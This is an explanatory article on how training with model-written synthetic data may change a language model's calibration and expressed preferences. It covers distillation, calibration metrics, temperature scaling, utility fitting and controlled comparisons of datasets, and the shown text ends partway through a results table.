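# Does training on model-written data distort a language model's confidence and preferences?

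## What are synthetic data, and what are a model's confidence and preferences?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Developers used to train these models almost entirely on text written by people, such as web pages, books, program code and answers from hired annotators. They now also use synthetic data, meaning training text written by a language model, even if a person later selected or edited it. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 29 practitioners and experts for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*. They describe a spectrum between "real" and "synthetic" data, because human choices shape model-written text too.

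Synthetic data can raise a model's test scores, but higher scores don't show whether the data also changed the model's confidence or preferences. Confidence is how sure a model is of its answers, and it is useful only if the model is right about as often as its confidence implies. Preferences are the answers, things and values the model favours. They matter to anyone who asks a model for advice or uses one to grade work.

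### How a model learns from text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries, a probability of coming next. To write, it draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the process.

A coat costs 100 euros. A shop raises the price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. What does the coat cost now? The right answer is 96 euros, because the cut applies to 120 euros. The tempting wrong answer is 100. A model about to give its answer might assign a probability of 0.80 to the token "96", 0.15 to "100" and 0.05 to all other tokens together.

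Training adjusts the network's parameters, written $\theta$, so that the tokens that really come next in the training text become more probable. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. In the example, the loss at that position is about 0.22 if the training text continues with "96" and about 1.90 if it continues with "100". The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which built a family of six open models, describes each token in *K2-Horizon* (2026) as "a label for the context before it".

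Over many texts, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. If seven in ten authors who answer the coat question write 96 and three write 100, the model does best by giving those tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. These probabilities describe what the authors write, so they are only as good a guide to the truth as the authors are. If a language model writes the training data instead, the target becomes the frequencies in that model's output.

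Developers train language models in stages. The first stage, pretraining, takes most of the computing. The model predicts the next token across an enormous corpus, 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest K2-Horizon model, and acquires most of its knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same loss to a much smaller set of demonstrations, typically prompts with good answers, to teach the model to respond to requests.

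In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores instead of imitating a text. It writes its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. A checker for the coat question might give one point to every attempt that ends in 96 and none to the rest. This score doesn't reward the model for keeping a probability of 0.15 on "100", even if the model goes wrong 15% of the time.

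### Who writes and who learns

In the simplest case, called distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) writes answers and another model (the student) learns to reproduce them. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, write the objective as maximising the expected value of $\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)$, where $x$ is a prompt and $\hat{y}$ the teacher's answer. This is the same cross-entropy loss used for human-written text, applied to text written by a model. Shimabucoro and colleagues had two models, LLaMa2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, each answer 52,000 prompts, and fine-tuned three students on each set of answers.

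Developers do the same on a far larger scale. For K2-Horizon, two models from other companies, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, wrote more than 1.2 trillion tokens of step-by-step solutions to about 250 million mathematics problems. The K2 Team did not check the solutions against reference answers. It argues that a solution with a wrong result still contains thousands of valid tokens, and it treats the mistakes as ordinary label noise. That view is reasonable for learning arithmetic but less reassuring for confidence, because a wrong "100" at the end of the coat problem is the token whose probability reflects the model's confidence in its answer.

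Training a model on its own answers is called self-training. In two of the pairings that Shimabucoro and colleagues tested, teacher and student were the same model. If a model trained on a very large, unfiltered sample of its own text, the frequencies in the data would match the probabilities it already assigns, so training would on average leave them unchanged. But developers usually filter the sample. For the coat question, they might draw several answers and keep only those that end in 96. Every answer to that question in the data would then end in 96, although the model had given 96 a probability of 0.80.

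Sometimes the model writing the training data is given the answer. A developer puts both the coat question and its answer into the prompt, asks for a worked explanation, and then trains the student on only the question and the explanation. The writer may be a teacher or a copy of the student. Either way, it had an answer that the student won't have, so its explanation can reach 96 without false starts or expressions of doubt. The student learns to write just as confidently when given only the question.

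Model-written pretraining documents look more like ordinary documents than like answers. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) treats producing them as a choice of prompt, generator model and source pages, and presents a dataset of 486 billion tokens made with the best combination. The simplest recipe in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) has a generator rewrite each real document as an English Wikipedia article, then mixes the rewrites with the originals. The rewrites average 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for documents in the source collection. A blogger's hesitant attempt at the coat question could become an encyclopedia entry on percentages that leaves out the hesitation.

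### Sampled text and full probabilities

A teacher that answers the coat question once passes on a single token at the decisive place. The 0.15 it gave to "100" appears nowhere in the text. A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities can train the student on those instead. The loss at that position then becomes a sum over the whole vocabulary,

$$-\sum_{v} q(v)\,\log p_\theta(v)$$

where $q(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$. The table shows which probabilities would give the student its lowest loss if the coat question were all it had to learn.

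| What the student learns from | "96" | "100" | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer, which happens to be 96 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Very many sampled answers, unfiltered | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Very many sampled answers, wrong ones discarded | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The teacher's full probabilities | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

In practice, a student model trains on many similar questions and can learn the frequencies of answers across them, so training on single samples need not erase all of the teacher's uncertainty. But if a developer filters out the wrong answers, more data filtered the same way will not restore the 0.15.

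The Chinese developer DeepSeek used full probabilities to build its V4 models. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) it describes on-policy distillation with more than ten specialist teachers: the student writes the text, and the teachers supply target probabilities for each token of it. The loss is a weighted sum,

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

with $\pi_\theta$ for the student's probabilities, $\pi_{E_i}$ for those of teacher $i$ and $w_i$ for that teacher's weight. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part. In this direction it punishes the student heavily for tokens that are improbable under the teacher, and more lightly for dropping alternatives that the teacher allows.

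Earlier systems often estimated this divergence from the one token the student had sampled. DeepSeek found these estimates were noisy and often made training unstable. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also covers a compromise in which the student learns from only the teacher's few most probable tokens.

Many developers can obtain only a teacher's text. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), for instance, trains on the solutions its two teachers write, without access to their weights, probabilities or hidden reasoning.

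### How common synthetic data are

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the official template covers synthetic data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that wrote synthetic data for it, along with specialised internal and third-party models used where data are scarce. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) also confirms the use of synthetic text, some of it from models that the company has not put on the market.

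Neither company gives amounts. AIAL, a lab at Trinity College Dublin, grades both documents D+ for usefulness in *GPAI Training Transparency*, its overview of 80 such summaries. Not every developer uses synthetic data. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* lists an open Swiss model, Apertus-70B, whose developers said they used none.

Developers of open models disclose more. The K2 Team put about 10 trillion synthetic tokens into pretraining, and four of its six models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens produced for a mix of 20 trillion. The largest model was trained on 17 trillion tokens from that mix. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens are web pages rewritten by a model, for example as questions and answers or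 in the tone of a lesson. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a Korean team updated a corpus of 8.2 trillion tokens with new synthetic text from its own models and from stronger open ones.

Synthetic data are attractive because they can improve a model's performance. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that adding synthetic legal texts to a smaller model's pretraining raised its average accuracy on a legal benchmark from 64.6 to 74.7. DeepSeek did not change its post-training algorithms for a later model, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of the gains to better synthetic data and practice environments. However, practitioners told Kapania and colleagues in 2024 that they mostly checked the quality of synthetic data by "spot-checking" or "eyeballing" it.

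The widespread use of synthetic data also complicates research. Suppose researchers fine-tune one copy of a current model on human answers and another on a teacher model's answers. The base model may well have already learned from trillions of model-written tokens, in which case the experiment measures the effect of adding more model-written data and can't show what a model trained without any would be like.

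### Confidence and calibration

Token confidence is the probability that a model assigns to the tokens of its answer, such as 0.80 for "96" in the coat example. Anyone with access to the probabilities can read it off, but it needs careful interpretation. The same answer can take several forms ("96", "€96", "ninety-six"), which split the probability between them. A model that writes out its working first may also assign a probability near 1 to whatever number the working implies. If it wrote early on that the two price changes cancel out, it will almost certainly answer "100", even though it was uncertain when it chose that method several sentences earlier.

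Stated confidence is the confidence expressed in a model's output, in words or numbers, for example "I am 90% sure". The model generates this statement by next-token prediction, like any other text, so it need not match the token confidence. A model may give "96" a probability of 0.80 and output "I am 90% sure", or give it 0.55 and output "certainly". Fine-tuning on text whose authors write "certainly" could raise stated confidence while leaving the probabilities of the answers roughly unchanged.

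Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Checking calibration takes a large set of answers, because a single answer, such as the one to the coat question, is either right or wrong.

Calibration is also different from skill. A model that answers 60% of a test correctly and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated on that test, even though its reports don't help identify its errors. If further training raises its accuracy to 70% and its confidence to 90%, it becomes more accurate but worse calibrated.

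### Expressed and internal preferences

An expressed preference is what a model favours when someone asks it, makes it choose or uses it as a judge. For example, a researcher might show a model two correct replies to the coat question, one that reads "96 euros" and one with four lines of working, and ask which is better. Shimabucoro and colleagues collected models' verdicts on many pairs of answers and counted how often a model picked the longer answer, or the answer from a particular family of models. Researchers can also ask for a favourite animal, or for a choice between honesty and kindness.

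Saying that a model has an internal preference is a stronger claim. It means that some state inside the network represents one option as better and causes the choice. The verdict alone cannot establish this. The model may tend to pick whichever reply comes second, in which case swapping the order would reverse the result. Or it may have learned from its training text that judges praise detail, and repeat that praise while its own answers stay as short as before.

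To support the stronger claim, which is about the inside of the network, a researcher can first test whether the model's choice stays the same when the wording, order and task change. This tests only the model's outputs, so the researcher also needs to measure something inside the network. Preferably, the researcher would find the state in the network's activations, alter it, and see whether the choice changes too.

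## How is a change in confidence or preference measured?

To find out whether training changed a model, researchers ask the same questions of two versions, either the model before and after training or two copies trained on different data. Measuring confidence requires a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). Most benchmarks already provide both. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, so outsiders who want to know how a developer's training data affected a model's confidence have to measure the effect themselves.

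### Four scores for confidence

Let $p_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $N$ be the number of answers. The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)$$

A positive gap means that the model is too sure overall. But excess confidence in some answers can cancel out a lack of it in others. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces this problem by sorting answers into $M$ groups of similar confidence, often ten equal intervals from 0 to 1. It then averages the size of the mismatch in each group $B_m$, ignoring its sign:

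$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of right answers in the group and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their mean confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about shop prices. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence, and 28 of those (70%) are right. The model is too sure in the first group and not sure enough in the second, by 0.10 each time:

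$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.80 - 0.90| + 0.4 \times |0.70 - 0.60| = 0.10$$

Mean confidence is 0.78 and accuracy 0.76, so the overconfidence gap is only 0.02.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and the best way to get a low score is to report the true probability of being right. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. In the example, the score is 0.19. Miscalibration adds 0.010, resolution subtracts 0.002 because the two groups differ in accuracy, and uncertainty adds the remaining 0.182, which depends only on the overall accuracy of 76%. A falling Brier score can therefore mean better calibration, better separation of right from wrong answers, or more right answers.

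The fourth score, AUROC, measures discrimination. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but it has a simpler reading as a probability:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}\bigr)$$

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC in terms of a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets that would be won, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. In the shop example, the right answer has the higher confidence in 32% of pairs, and 50% of pairs are ties. The AUROC is therefore 0.32 + 0.50/2 = 0.57, so this model's confidence gives little help in finding its mistakes.

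### How ECE can mislead

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gives every answer 96% confidence and is right 57% of the time has an ECE of 0.39. If it gives every answer 70% confidence instead, its ECE falls to 0.13, but its confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers. The table adds two more cases with the same accuracy.

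| Confidence the model gives | Overconfidence gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% to every answer | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 70% to every answer | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 57% to every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 96% to right answers, 70% to wrong ones | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

The model in the third row has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out this degenerate case. The model in the last row has a poor ECE, but a user who knew how its confidence differs between right and wrong answers could pick out every mistake.

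The first row simplifies results from a real model. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 600 multiple-choice questions. The model's mean confidence was 0.963 and its accuracy was 0.573. Nearly all of its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.391 came from overconfidence. Almost any training that made its probabilities less extreme would have lowered its ECE, whether or not its confidence became more informative.

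ECE also depends on the number of groups. Because it uses the absolute value of each mismatch, chance differences in small groups add up instead of cancelling out, so two models tested on a few hundred questions can differ slightly in ECE by chance alone.

### Temperature scaling

A network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each option and then converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits $z_k$ by one number $T$ before the conversion:

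$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability out, and one below 1 concentrates it. In the coat question, the probabilities are 0.80 for "96", 0.15 for "100" and 0.05 for everything else, treated here as a single option. A temperature of 2 changes these to 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. A temperature of 0.5 gives "96" a probability of 0.96. Temperature scaling never changes which answer is most probable, so it doesn't change accuracy, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) explains.

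A researcher chooses the temperature $T$ by taking questions with known answers and finding the value that gives those answers the lowest cross-entropy loss, as *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes. For an overconfident network, this value is above 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) shows such a network, for which scaling raises the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread.

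Studies need to report overall confidence and discrimination separately, because problems with each need different fixes and a single ECE figure does not show which one changed. If synthetic data make a student 20 points too confident on every question, one well-chosen temperature can remove most of the damage after training, but if they make the student equally sure of its right and wrong answers, no temperature can generally restore the difference.

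However, changing the temperature can change AUROC when questions have more than two options, because it can reorder the questions by their top probabilities. *EpiCaR* describes AUROC as unaffected by temperature, which is correct only when each question has two options. Suppose one question's four options have probabilities of 0.62, 0.13, 0.125 and 0.125, and another's have 0.60, 0.39, 0.005 and 0.005. A temperature of 2 lowers the first question's top probability to 0.42 and the second's to 0.50, so the second now ranks higher. Sumit and colleagues therefore recomputed AUROC after rescaling. In the two cases they report, it moved by less than 0.01, which suggests that the effect is usually small.

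They also used temperature scaling to avoid the flaw in raw ECE when tracking a model through repeated self-training. They fitted a temperature to the starting model on a random half of the questions. It averaged 10.5, which is extreme, and lowered ECE on the other half to 0.074. They then applied the same temperature to the later model, computed its overconfidence gap on the held-out half, swapped the halves, and averaged the results. This gap, which they call calibration drift, can show confidence rising or falling, because a model that starts at 96% confidence has little room to rise, but after calibration it starts near 57%.

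### Reading off token confidence

Token confidence is easiest to obtain on multiple-choice tests. The researcher reads the probabilities of the letters A to D at the point where the model answers, divides each by their sum, and takes the largest as the model's confidence. Models may favour a letter regardless of the question, so Sumit and colleagues subtracted each letter's average log-probability over the whole test. They also kept the values at full precision, because 283 of the 600 answers had a confidence of at least 0.999999 at the start. Rounding would have produced so many ties that any drop in the model's confidence would have seemed to improve its AUROC.

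A written answer has no such fixed set of options. Multiplying the probabilities of its tokens gives the probability of that exact wording, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. Researchers correct for length by taking the $n$th root of the product for an answer of $n$ tokens, or by averaging the token probabilities. Both corrections still measure only one wording, though the same answer can be worded in many ways. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets of Miscalibration*, recommend grouping answers that mean the same. If a model answers a question ten times and seven of the answers mean "96 euros", the researcher can take 0.7 as its confidence. This approach needs no access to the probabilities, but it takes several times as much computation because the model has to answer each question repeatedly.

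### Reading off stated confidence

To measure stated confidence, researchers prompt the model to give a percentage with its answer or to convey its certainty in words, which must then be converted to numbers. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked up to ten people in each of seven languages what range of confidence each of 80 answers expressed. They kept the spread of these judgments instead of assigning a single value to a word like "probably", because readers disagreed and the disagreement varied by language.

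Terranova and colleagues then compared the methods on 23 models. On multiple-choice questions, letter probabilities were best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, hedged wording and, last, stated percentages. Models tended to give percentages in multiples of five, and some stated less than 25% confidence in an answer chosen from four options, although random guessing would be right 25% of the time. When a smaller group of models wrote answers freely, hedged wording was better calibrated than average token probability, with an ECE of 0.490 against 0.537, though both were poorly calibrated. In free text, token probability reflects how predictable the wording is as well as how likely the answer is to be true.

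The two kinds of confidence can disagree because the model predicts the answer and the statement about it separately. In an example Hu and colleagues describe from earlier research, models told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time repeat that figure correctly when asked, but the probabilities they assign to "heads" and "tails" when simulating a toss do not match it.

Asking for stated confidence can also change token confidence. In tests by Terranova and colleagues, the letter probabilities had a mean ECE of 0.11 with a plain prompt and 0.28 when a prompt with five examples asked for hedged answers. Across the models tested, instruction tuning worsened the calibration of token probabilities and repeated samples but improved the calibration of stated confidence. Researchers who claim that a dataset made a model "overconfident" therefore need to specify which kind of confidence they measured.

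### Pairwise judging

The simplest way to test a model's preference is to show it many pairs of answers and have it pick the better one in each. If the model picks the longer answer 50% of the time, it has no preference for length. A rise from 55% to 70% after training is evidence that its preference has changed.

A model may also favour whichever answer comes first. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests models as booking agents, found that some models did this even with five options. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 61% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The usual remedy is to show every pair in both orders. A model that always picks the first answer then picks each answer exactly 50% of the time, so its position bias isn't mistaken for a preference.

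Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used this procedure to compare the quality of texts. They gave three judge models each pair in both orders, with no information about how the texts were produced. They took the majority verdict and did not count ties. A majority vote suits that purpose because it reduces the effect of each judge's peculiarities. A researcher studying those peculiarities, for example to find out what synthetic data did to one judge, has to keep the judges' verdicts separate.

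If the longer answers in the pairs are also more accurate, a model that picks them 70% of the time may be choosing them for their accuracy. Testing whether it favours length requires pairs in which both answers are equally accurate.

### Utility models fitted to forced choices

Researchers can rank a language model's preferences among many things by asking it for many pairwise choices and fitting a utility model to them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each question offered two outcomes, and the model had to reply "A" or "B". In most experiments, they asked each question ten times, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

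The utility model assumes that every outcome $x$ has an average value $\mu_x$ and that the value varies around this average with variance $\sigma_x^2$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the language model chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Pr(x \text{ chosen over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

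If two outcomes have equal averages, each is chosen half the time. If the average for $x$ is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, $x$ is chosen 84% of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best reproduce the recorded choices. The researcher then checks how well these values predict choices left out of the fitting.

Comparing options in pairs takes many queries. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compared all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios ten times each, which took 102,960 queries for a single language model. Mazeika and colleagues reduced the number of queries by concentrating on pairs whose order was still uncertain.

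They found that the fit was better for larger models, and that in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. They concluded that large models have coherent value systems. Some of the values were disturbing. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the fitting on seven newer models, and the utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

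A researcher can fit utilities before and after training and correlate the two sets. A high correlation means that training preserved the ranking, but the choices may still have become more decisive, which is worth checking separately. When *PriceBench* varied the format of its questions, the models' choices between price and reviews became more or less clear-cut, but wherever both effects could be estimated, no model switched which one it favored. Training could likewise make a model choose an option 90% of the time instead of 60% without changing the order of its preferences.

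### Does a forced choice reveal a preference?

A test that allows only "A" or "B" as an answer gives a model no way to indicate indifference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined this by having GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others, broadly as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found similar behaviour in 24 models. When its questions about stated preferences allowed "equal preference" or "depends", models gave one of those answers between 48% and 100% of the time.

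In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues had already replied to part of this objection. They argue that models express indifference in forced choices by picking the same letter in both orders. GPT-4o answered "A" whether a car or $3,000 came first, but it chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns the constant "A" into a 50% preference, and utilities fitted to such averages predicted the remaining choices better. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also stayed similar across seven languages and changes in punctuation, question wording and option labels.

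Those checks all kept the two-option format, so they don't explain why a neutral option erased the differences between countries. GPT-4o may be close to indifferent, with the forced format magnifying tiny leanings, or it may have learned in training to say it is neutral about human lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked outright. The two experiments can't show which explanation is right. Studies of synthetic data should offer a neutral option in some questions, because training might change how often a model chooses it.

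Another challenge comes from *Incoherent Values?* (2026), in which Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar wrote stronger and weaker versions of 100 of the original outcomes, with seven steps for each. They had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A model that likes an outcome for some quality should choose it at least as often when it has more of that quality. GPT-5.4 did so across all seven steps in 41% of comparisons with reasoning switched off and 59% with it switched on. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. Still, it shows that a utility model can predict choices among a fixed set of outcomes without predicting how the language model will respond to slightly altered ones.

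Fitted utilities also don't predict how well a model works. Zhou and Ackerman told models that if their text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Texts written for an outcome the model had ranked highly beat texts written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to write better texts, since those written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of their comparisons. Fitted utilities are therefore evidence of expressed preferences, not internal ones. Researchers look for internal preferences by probing the network's hidden states.

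### Value questionnaires

Another method, which takes less work, is to give a model survey questions written for people, turn its answers into numbers and compare them with the answers of people in different countries. Khan and colleagues did this for five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, using 180 questions with responses from 15 countries. They then changed details that should not affect the answers. They listed the options from "very important" to "not at all important" in one version and reversed the order in another. Some prompts asked for only the option's number, and others asked for its full text.

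Reversing the options changed every model's answers, often by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation of the differences between countries. Shifts of that size could make a model appear to have moved from one country's views to another's. Results also depended on the prompt when models compared job applications. Giving the model the role of career coach instead of hiring manager or applicant changed which cultural style it favoured on three of six dimensions, and so did asking it to explain its reasoning before rating.

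Khan and colleagues allow that models' answers may be stable in narrower circumstances, and they do not conclude that such surveys are worthless. Comparing two students is easier than placing one model on a map of human cultures, because a distortion that affects both students equally cancels out, though it won't if training changed how strongly one of them reacts to format. Suppose a student fine-tuned on synthetic data has learned to choose the first option. On a survey that always lists "very important" first, it will seem to have acquired strong values. The remedy is to ask every question in several formats and count a change only if it is larger than the variation between formats.

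### The comparison that isolates synthetic data

Showing that synthetic data caused a change requires both good measures and an experiment in which only the author of the answers differs. The researcher starts with two copies of the same base model and one list of prompts. People write the answers used to train the first copy, and a language model writes the answers for the second. Both copies train on the same amount of text for the same number of steps, with the same settings.

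Differences in prompts can easily distort a comparison of model-written and human-written training data. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-7B on Alpaca, which a GPT model wrote, and another on OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote, then compared their calibration. They used the same number of examples from each collection. But the GPT model wrote Alpaca's prompts as well as its answers, starting from only 175 tasks, and Alpaca was much more uniform than OpenAssistant. A difference in calibration could therefore come from the narrower range of questions rather than from who wrote the answers.

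Two training sets with the same number of examples can also contain different amounts of text. If people write 100 tokens per answer and the model writes 300, then with 10,000 answers each, the student trained on human answers gets one million tokens and the student trained on model answers gets three million. To reduce this difference, the researcher can ask the model for shorter answers or select pairs of similar length.

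Comparisons between training runs need to control for the number of training steps (updates to the model's parameters), because a student that makes more updates has more opportunity to change, whatever data it trains on. To test whether training twice on each answer affects confidence, Sumit and colleagues compared one pass through 3,000 answers with two passes through half of them, so that both runs made the same number of updates.

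Answers written by people and by a model can differ in accuracy, tone and vocabulary, and the basic comparison measures the combined effect of all these differences. For example, if the people are right 80% of the time and the model 95%, the student trained on the model's answers sees more correct ones. To find out how much accuracy contributes, the researcher can train a third student on a selection of the model's answers of which 80% are right. Any filtering in the basic comparison has to apply to both authors, because discarding only the model's wrong answers would mix the effect of the author with the effect of the filter.

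The researcher should also test the base model on the same questions with all the measures. For example, if the base model has an overconfidence gap of 0.12, the student trained on synthetic data has a gap of 0.10, and the one trained on human answers has a gap of 0.04, then both kinds of data reduced overconfidence, and the human answers reduced it more. Without the base model's result, synthetic data could seem to have made the model overconfident. Results also vary by chance with the order of the examples and the sampling of the model's answers, so each student needs several training runs before a difference of a few hundredths is meaningful.

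## Is model-written text worse for calibration than human-written text?

In the most direct comparison, from 2023, a model trained on model-written text was worse calibrated than one trained on human-written text, but the two datasets differed in much more than who wrote them. Later experiments found large differences between datasets that both came mostly from GPT models, so authorship alone is a poor predictor of how a dataset will affect a model's confidence.

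### Alpaca against OpenAssistant

Zhu and colleagues trained one copy of LLaMA-7B on GPT-written Alpaca and the other on volunteer-written OpenAssistant, each for three epochs (passes through the data). They compared the two models' ECE on three tests. The first was predicting the next token at a random point in ordinary English text. The second was predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, which requires factual knowledge. The third was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

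When training updated all of the model's parameters, Alpaca raised ECE the most. OpenAssistant raised it less. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated after one epoch than LLaMA-7B was before fine-tuning, perhaps because it had learned to follow instructions. Its ECE then rose quickly in the later epochs. Zhu and colleagues present the errors in bar charts instead of a table, so their result is more useful for ranking the datasets than for estimating the size of the gap.

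They repeated the experiment with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA students were better calibrated than fully fine-tuned ones on all three tests, and further epochs often changed their ECE by only about 0.001. On MMLU, the LoRA student trained on Alpaca behaved much like the students trained on OpenAssistant, so the same model-written text harmed calibration much less when training could change less of the network.

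Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap between the datasets to diversity, though they admit that this explanation rests mostly on intuition. They converted every response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and plotted the results in two dimensions. OpenAssistant's responses spread out evenly, while Alpaca's formed dense clusters. The plot shows that Alpaca is more uniform, but not that uniformity caused the miscalibration. To test that, a researcher could train one model on a varied selection from Alpaca and another on a repetitive one, then compare their calibration.

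Zhu and colleagues do not report matching the two datasets on format, length or topic, so differences in these could also explain the gap. Many OpenAssistant examples have a personal or emotional tone, while Alpaca's examples are more alike in format and content.

The format of training data can affect calibration a great deal. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B on a toy task, which was to pick which of four options matched a given English word and reply in the form "(A)". In one version, only the opening bracket counted towards the loss, so the model learned the format without practising the choice. Its confidence on MMLU stayed close to that of the pretrained model when given examples. In another version, only the letter counted, and the model became overconfident on MMLU,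 although the task taught it nothing about the exam's subjects. A dataset full of short, definite answers might therefore harm calibration on such exams more than a conversational one, whether a person or a model wrote it.

The comparison does have an advantage over newer ones because LLaMA-7B came out in early 2023, when the web contained much less model-written text. The human-data condition was therefore closer to purely human than it would be with most current base models.

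### Differences between model-written datasets

In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) trained three newer models on Alpaca, OpenHermes and Tulu3Mixture. OpenHermes is mostly GPT-4 output, and Tulu3Mixture combines human-written and model-written examples. The table gives the trained models' ECE on MMLU.

| Base model | Alpaca | Tulu3Mixture | OpenHermes |
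|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.134 | 0.096 | 0.071 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.113 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
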